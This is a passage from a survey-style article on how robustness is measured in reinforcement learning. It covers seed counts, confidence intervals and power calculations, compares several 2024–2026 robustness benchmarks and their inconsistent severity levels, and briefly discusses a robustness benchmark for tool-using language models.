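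The third tool, the interquartile mean, suits robustness less well. It discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, which makes it stable when there are few runs. A method that scored 90 in four fifths of the tests and 0 in the others would have an interquartile mean of 90. This can be acceptable when comparing typical performance, but robustness tests are usually meant to find the low scores that the interquartile mean discards.

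### How many seeds a comparison needs

Recent work shows that results from a few seeds can be unreliable even when reported with a confidence interval. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls a result from a single seed "an anecdote". *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for methods that must stay within safety limits, trained each method with 20 seeds on eight tasks. The half-width of the 95 per cent confidence interval was about 90 per cent of the mean with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. On two tasks, the interval with three seeds was narrower than the one with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

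Tanaka and Mahmood add that a confidence interval describes uncertainty about the mean, not how much runs differ. The interval shrinks towards zero as the number of runs grows, even if a third of them fail. They trained PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 tasks, and only about 32 per cent of the sets of scores were consistent with a bell curve. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30 per cent of the PPO runs failed, but the range of one standard deviation around the mean did not include them.

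One proposed metric is the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of returns across runs, divided by the range of possible returns. This would have revealed the failed pendulum runs. It is less informative with five seeds, because the percentiles are then close to the lowest and highest results. A small distance can also mean that every run failed, so the median should be reported too.

The number of seeds required depends mostly on how small a difference the researcher wants to detect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on using reinforcement learning to refine models that are already trained, gives a rule for this. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between seeds, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per method, and a gain of 2 points takes 99. Halving the difference quadruples the number of seeds. These figures match the standard formula for a 5 per cent significance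 level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference:

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the two methods' standard deviations between seeds, and $\Delta$ is the true difference between their means. The table applies the formula to the worst-case returns of M2TD3 and domain randomisation in RRLS, which used ten seeds. The intervals allow for the methods' different standard deviations, and the last column assumes the true difference equals the measured one.

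| Robot | M2TD3's lead | 95 per cent interval | Seeds needed per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,303 | 1,790 to 2,816 | Under 5 |
| Cheetah | −180 | −868 to 509 | 245 |
| Hopper | 29 | −113 to 171 | 436 |
| Humanoid | 7,014 | −18,800 to 32,800 | 239 |
| Walker | 896 | −146 to 1,938 | 24 |

Ten seeds were plenty for the ant but too few for the other four robots. Among those four, a realistic number of extra runs would probably settle the comparison only for the walker. For the hopper, a lead of 29 would hardly matter in practice even if 436 seeds confirmed it.

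Testing many pairs of methods makes chance findings more likely. Five methods form ten pairs, so comparing them on five robots takes 50 tests. If no method were really better than another, about 2.5 of these tests would appear significant at the 5 per cent level. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends correcting for this, for example with the Bonferroni method, which would lower the threshold for 50 tests from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent. M2TD3's lead on the ant easily meets the stricter threshold.

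The intervals in the table are approximate because they assume that the mean return over ten seeds roughly follows a bell curve. A bootstrap would avoid that assumption, but it requires the result of every training run, and the RRLS tables give only means and standard deviations. Agarwal and colleagues published all their individual runs so that others could do such calculations. The equivalent for a robustness test is one return for every combination of seed and setting. With RRLS's mesh of 1,000 settings and ten seeds, that is 10,000 numbers per method and task, which would fit in a small file.

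## What the shared benchmarks fix and what they leave to each author

Published returns from two papers are comparable only if both papers tested the same settings, which a shared benchmark can supply.

The Real-World RL suite, which Zhang and colleagues used for their Robust-AUC tests, dates from 2020. Chen and colleagues compared it with later benchmarks and report that it covers three of the four basic parts of the decision process (observations, actions, transitions and rewards), and that it can add delays and combine disturbances. ODRL (2024) covers only one of the four and mainly concerns the dynamics. According to the same comparison, neither project tested any robust methods, so both supplied test conditions but left others to compare methods.

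Four newer benchmarks go further. The most recent, from *OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), has piano-playing tasks for one to five simulated hands. The table shows what each benchmark specifies for each part of a standard.

| Benchmark | Settings | Adversary | Statistic | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRLS, 2024 | Printed ranges of masses and friction on six tasks | Outside forces, from an adversary that each method trains for itself | Lowest return and mean return | Ordinary training scores 0, M2TD3 scores 1 |
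| *Robust Gymnasium*, 2025 | Over 60 tasks; users choose the disturbance, its size and its timing | Any program the user supplies, including a language model | Usually the return in the original environment | Raw return |
| RobustRLlib (Chen and colleagues), October 2026 | 273 fixed configurations | Attacks on observations and actions, at fixed sizes | Mean, taken in stages | Fixed reference returns score 0 and 100 |
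| OmniPiano (Xu and colleagues), November 2026 | 216 task settings, with disturbances at three levels | None, only random noise and constant shifts | Curves of reward and note accuracy | Raw reward; accuracy from 0 to 1 |

These benchmarks use similar tasks and tools but have no common metric. Most of their tasks run in the same physics simulator, MuJoCo, through the same software interface, and the benchmarks sort disturbances into similar categories. RRLS and RobustRLlib both produce normalised scores, but from different statistics and reference points. *Robust Gymnasium* and OmniPiano mostly show reward curves without computing a robustness score from them.

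Benchmarks that use the same task can also test it under different conditions. RRLS changes the hopper's masses and friction, while the main test in RobustRLlib changes its gravity, body shape and motor strength.

### Disturbances during training

*Robust Gymnasium* offers the widest choice of tasks. The user picks a task from one of eleven families, which include robot arms, walking robots and teams of agents. The user then chooses a disturbance to the observations, rewards, actions or environment, and sets it to occur at every step, at intervals or only during testing. Not every task supports every disturbance, but two groups would still be unlikely to assemble the same test by chance.

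One of the available adversaries is a language model. It receives a description of the task with the current state and reward, and returns a false state for the policy to act on. On the four-legged ant task, it reduced a PPO policy's return more than random noise within the same limits did. Another group would need the same model and instructions to repeat the attack.

The paper's usual metric is performance in the "original (deployment) environment". The phrase is ambiguous, because the paper's own framework allows the environment in use to differ from the original one. What the return measures also depends on when the disturbance acts:

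| Training | Test | What the return measures |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | Disturbed | How a finished policy copes with unfamiliar conditions |
| Disturbed | Disturbed in the same way | How well a method learns a harder task |
| Disturbed | Undisturbed | How much a method learns despite the disturbance |

Only the first design measures how robust a fixed policy is to a change. In the paper's tests of PPO on the cheetah, noise in the observations or actions reduced the return faster when it appeared only during testing, so the same method looks more robust when it has trained with the noise.

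The paper's main tests of four robust methods use the second design. On tasks where a robot arm opens a door or lifts an object, RSC, a method designed to ignore misleading correlations, had steadier rewards than two other methods. This is evidence that RSC learns well in a disturbed environment, but it doesn't show how the trained policy would handle a disturbance that was absent from training.

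In an experiment that uses the third design, researchers trained PPO with noisy rewards and tested it without the noise. They suggest that the noise may even have improved the later return. If so, the noise would raise the score on the paper's usual metric, although the test was no harder than normal.

### How RobustRLlib specifies a disturbance

Chen and colleagues describe every disturbance by seven fields. One of their hopper tests, in which something repeatedly shoves the robot, uses all of them:

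| Field | What it states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Where the disturbance enters | Dynamics |
| Factor | What it changes | Force on the torso |
| Mode | How it is built | Non-stationary |
| Magnitude | How far it is from nominal | 60 newtons |
| Resampling rule | When random values change | A new direction for each push |
| Schedule | How it varies within an episode | 12 steps in every 250 |
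| Seed | Which random values to use | Fixes the order of directions |

The extra fields distinguish three hopper tests that could all be reported as "a 20 per cent change in motor strength". In one, the motors run at 0.8 times their normal strength throughout. In another, they weaken steadily from 1.0 to 0.8 over 1,000 steps, so their average over a full episode is about 0.9. In the third, they cycle between 0.8 and 1.2, with an average of about 1.0.

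The resampling rule also matters, because sensor noise that changes at every step partly averages out, but an error that stays constant for a whole episode does not.

The 273 configurations fall into three groups. The main group has 220 configurations that change one factor at a time, half for online methods, which learn by interacting with an environment, and half for offline methods. Another 44 come from 22 hopper disturbances, each used once for online and once for offline methods. The last 9 include the tests that combine disturbances. This count involves some judgement, because two of the 22 hopper entries are groups, one with three kinds of reward corruption and one with four reward delays.

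The paper also counts its methods in several ways. The library contains 23 programs, of which 6 are standard, 15 are robust and 2 combine robustness with safety limits. The "17 robust algorithms" in the abstract are the last two groups together. An appendix lists only 13 robust methods, apparently because it counts RARL and domain randomisation once each, while the library has two versions of each. The main comparison covers the 6 standard programs and 14 of the robust ones, 20 in total.

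### What the main comparison found

The robust methods had a higher average score than the standard ones at all four levels of disturbance. Their lead was 10.3 points at the mildest level and 5.1 at the harshest, and both groups scored lower at the harshest level. This is unusually broad evidence that robust training helps, but much of the lead may come from the ordinary methods that the robust ones are built on.

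Most robust methods add something to an ordinary method, such as an adversary or randomised physics, so Chen and colleagues also compared each one with its base method where they could. The table gives both leads in points, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Type of robust method | Lead over its own base method | Lead over all standard methods |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changes the learning process | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 (7.2 to 11.8) |
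| Online, changes the environment | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 (7.3 to 11.8) |
| Offline, changes the learning process | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 (1.3 to 4.4) |
| Offline, changes the data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 (4.2 to 11.1) |
| Offline, uses a generative model | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 (7.9 to 11.7) |

The generative methods have the largest lead over the standard group, but their lead over their own base method, IQL, could be zero. Three of the five figures in the middle column come from only one or two methods. The right-hand column has a different weakness, because it compares each type with all six standard methods even though the online and offline methods were tested on partly different tasks.

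Some of the robust methods also had the advantage of longer training. PPO trained for 2 million steps, while ATLA and ATLA-SA, the two methods that add an adversary for observations, trained for about 5 million. Chen and colleagues chose these budgets to match the original ATLA paper. That is reasonable for reproducing a published method, but two of the three comparisons behind the 5.5-point lead therefore mix the effect of the adversary with that of longer training.

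They also conclude that a method's claimed target does not reliably predict where it is strong. The results for the online methods support this less strongly. DR-SAC, a version of domain randomisation that targets changes in the dynamics, had the best results on dynamics and on delayed actions. ATLA-SA, which targets false observations, had the best results on observations and on disturbed actions. But RARL also targets the dynamics and did not lead there, and the offline leaders varied from one source to another. A claimed target therefore seems to be a fair guide to what a good method can do, but it does not help much in choosing between methods.

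Most of this evidence comes from the hopper, with five settings for each of the main sources. Two of the five observation tests use a gradient-based attack that requires a network without memory. ATLA-SA's network has memory, so ATLA-SA may lead on observations partly because the attack doesn't suit its network.

In the combined tests, ATLA-SA and the offline method RORL both fell below half of their undisturbed scores. The combined disturbances did more harm than any single source, unlike in some of Zhang and colleagues' joint tests. Changes in the dynamics were the most harmful single source, but this depends on the range chosen for each disturbance. On a task where a robot arm pushes an object, the mass of the arm's parts varied from 0.03 to 32 times nominal, while the typical sensor error was only an eighth of each reading's normal spread.

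### Levels that are not quite levels

The figures of 10.3 and 5.1 points depend on how Chen and colleagues sorted their settings into four levels. They describe the levels as distances from nominal, but the levels for motor strength don't follow a consistent rule. The table gives them as multiples of the nominal strength:

| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 ± 0.1 | 1 ± 0.2 | 1 ± 0.3 | 1 ± 0.4 |
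| Maze, online methods | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Car racing | 0.8, 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.4, 1.6 |
| Reaching arm | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Maze, offline methods | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

In the online maze, 0.8 and 1.2 are equally far from nominal but fall in different levels. Measuring distance by ratio doesn't explain this, because 0.8 is then slightly further away than 1.2 but falls in the milder level. 1.4 also counts as milder than 0.6 in the online maze but harsher in car racing. For the reaching arm, doubling the motor strength counts as the harshest change, although by ratio it would be the mildest of the four.

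The levels aren't comparable between tasks, either. The mildest setting in the offline maze, 0.4, is further from nominal than the harshest in the online maze, 0.6. The paper acknowledges that attacks on actions in these mazes have no natural distance from nominal, but these attacks have levels too. An attack that works against the policy's chosen action is in the mildest level for online methods and the harshest for offline ones.

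None of this affects the overall scores, which don't use the levels. The general decline from mild to harsh is probably real, since the hopper, cheetah and walker make up half of the tasks and have balanced pairs at every level. But the size of the lead at each level depends partly on how the researchers sorted the other half. They could check this by putting equally distant settings in the same level and recalculating the two leads.

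Severity labels aren't comparable between benchmarks. Xu and colleagues count a constant change in gravity of 1.5 metres per second squared as "high", but this is about 15 per cent of normal gravity and would fall between the two mildest levels for the hopper in RobustRLlib. Their "high" level of sensor noise is 0.15 for both bell-curve and uniform noise, but the number is a standard deviation for the first and the largest possible error for the second. The uniform noise therefore has a standard deviation of only about 0.087, so comparing the two at the same level doesn't separate the effect of the noise's shape from the effect of its size.

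### Failures that the return does not show

Even with the settings, the statistic and the scale fixed, a benchmark would still miss failures that the return doesn't measure. Chen and colleagues found a clear case with a simulated robot arm that had to open a drawer. They tested it in 14 conditions outside the training ranges, such as a heavier cabinet or a longer delay. An episode was a success if the drawer opened more than 30 centimetres, and safe if the total cost for straining the arm's joint limits stayed within a set budget.

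| Method | Successful episodes | Episodes within the safety budget |
|---|---|---|
| DR-PPO | 99.6% | 0% |
| SPiDR-PPO | 99.6% | 84% |

SPiDR-PPO learns to limit the safety cost, while DR-PPO is plain domain randomisation with no such limit, so the comparison is uneven. It still shows the risk of relying on a single score, because the mean, the minimum and an area score would all fail to separate the two methods if they used only success in opening the drawer.

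Xu and colleagues found a similar gap in piano playing. Besides the reward, they report an F1 score, which combines the share of pressed keys that were correct with the share of required keys that were pressed. In one experiment, two agents with two hands each played a fast piece with random noise added to their readings of the hands and keys. The noise changed the reward little but lowered the F1 score from about 0.29 to 0.15.

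A robustness score based on reward would have shown little loss, even though the playing was only about half as accurate. One likely reason is that the reward also gives credit for moving fingers close to the right keys and for saving energy, so an agent can keep much of its reward while hitting the wrong notes.

The size of a disturbance can be as misleading as the reward. Chen and colleagues tested a policy that uses camera images to insert a battery into a computer mouse. Under the strongest blur, the policy kept only a third of its normal performance. Changing the brightness altered the images about seven times as much but barely reduced performance. They also compared their disturbance levels with a real robot, whose measured delay and command noise matched the second of the four levels. This gives users some idea of which results apply to ordinary operation.

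### Language models that use tools

The same questions arise for language models that call external tools, such as a search service or a database. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 199 tasks with 22 kinds of disturbance, including typing errors in the request, duplicate tools, misleading tool descriptions and failed tool calls. They report three kinds of score: accuracy under disturbance, the loss of accuracy for each type of disturbance, and "retention", the share of normal accuracy that a model keeps. Retention excludes failed tool calls.

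The table compares four of the models. The retention values follow from the paper's formula and its printed losses.

| Model | Normal accuracy | Accuracy under disturbance | Loss from failed tool calls | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.749 | 0.529 | 0.250 | 0.71 |
| ToolRL-DR-Full | 0.643 | 0.463 | 0.231 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.518 | 0.341 | 0.174 | 0.64 |
| SFT-Clean-4k-3B | 0.598 | 0.267 | 0.577 | 0.64 |

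Qwen3-14B has the highest accuracy under disturbance of all 21 models, but the researchers' own model, ToolRL-DR-Full, has higher retention. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct loses the least accuracy from failed tool calls, but it started with less and has the second-lowest accuracy under disturbance. It ties with SFT-Clean-4k-3B on retention only because the formula excludes failed calls. If they were included, Llama would keep 65 per cent of its normal accuracy and SFT-Clean 49 per cent.

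Zhou and colleagues also run a public leaderboard that scores submitted answers with the program from their paper. This fixes both the tests and the scoring, but users still have to decide which reported number matters most to them.

### Who uses the benchmarks

A benchmark can become a standard only if researchers who did not build it use it, and there is little sign of this so far. Zhang and colleagues are clearly outside users of the Real-World RL suite, but they added their own metric to its tasks. The work on slowly drifting parameters uses robot tasks similar to those in RRLS, but RRLS's first two authors also led that work, so it doesn't count as independent use.

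Both of the newest benchmarks draw on *Robust Gymnasium*. Xu and colleagues build on its framework for disturbances, and Chen and colleagues keep its interface for random noise. But Shangding Gu is an author of all three papers, so this is one research network developing its own tools. Even so, the three papers don't share a way of scoring robustness.

Two method papers from 2025 also chose their tests differently, with Wu and colleagues taking theirs from a rival's paper and Ghosh and colleagues setting their own. In the same year, *Robust Gymnasium* said that researchers often test robust policies in "distinct, one-off environments". In October 2026, Chen and colleagues made almost the same complaint about existing methods. Two of them had also worked on *Robust Gymnasium*, so their view isn't independent, but they had good reason to notice if the earlier benchmark had solved the problem.

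RobustRLlib and OmniPiano are too new to tell how widely they will be used. RobustRLlib may have a better chance of being adopted because it comes with 17 robust methods, whereas RRLS and *Robust Gymnasium* tested four each by Chen and colleagues' count. A library that already runs many competing methods under fixed settings would save researchers from having to copy a rival's tests, and they might adopt its scoring rule because the code already calculates it.
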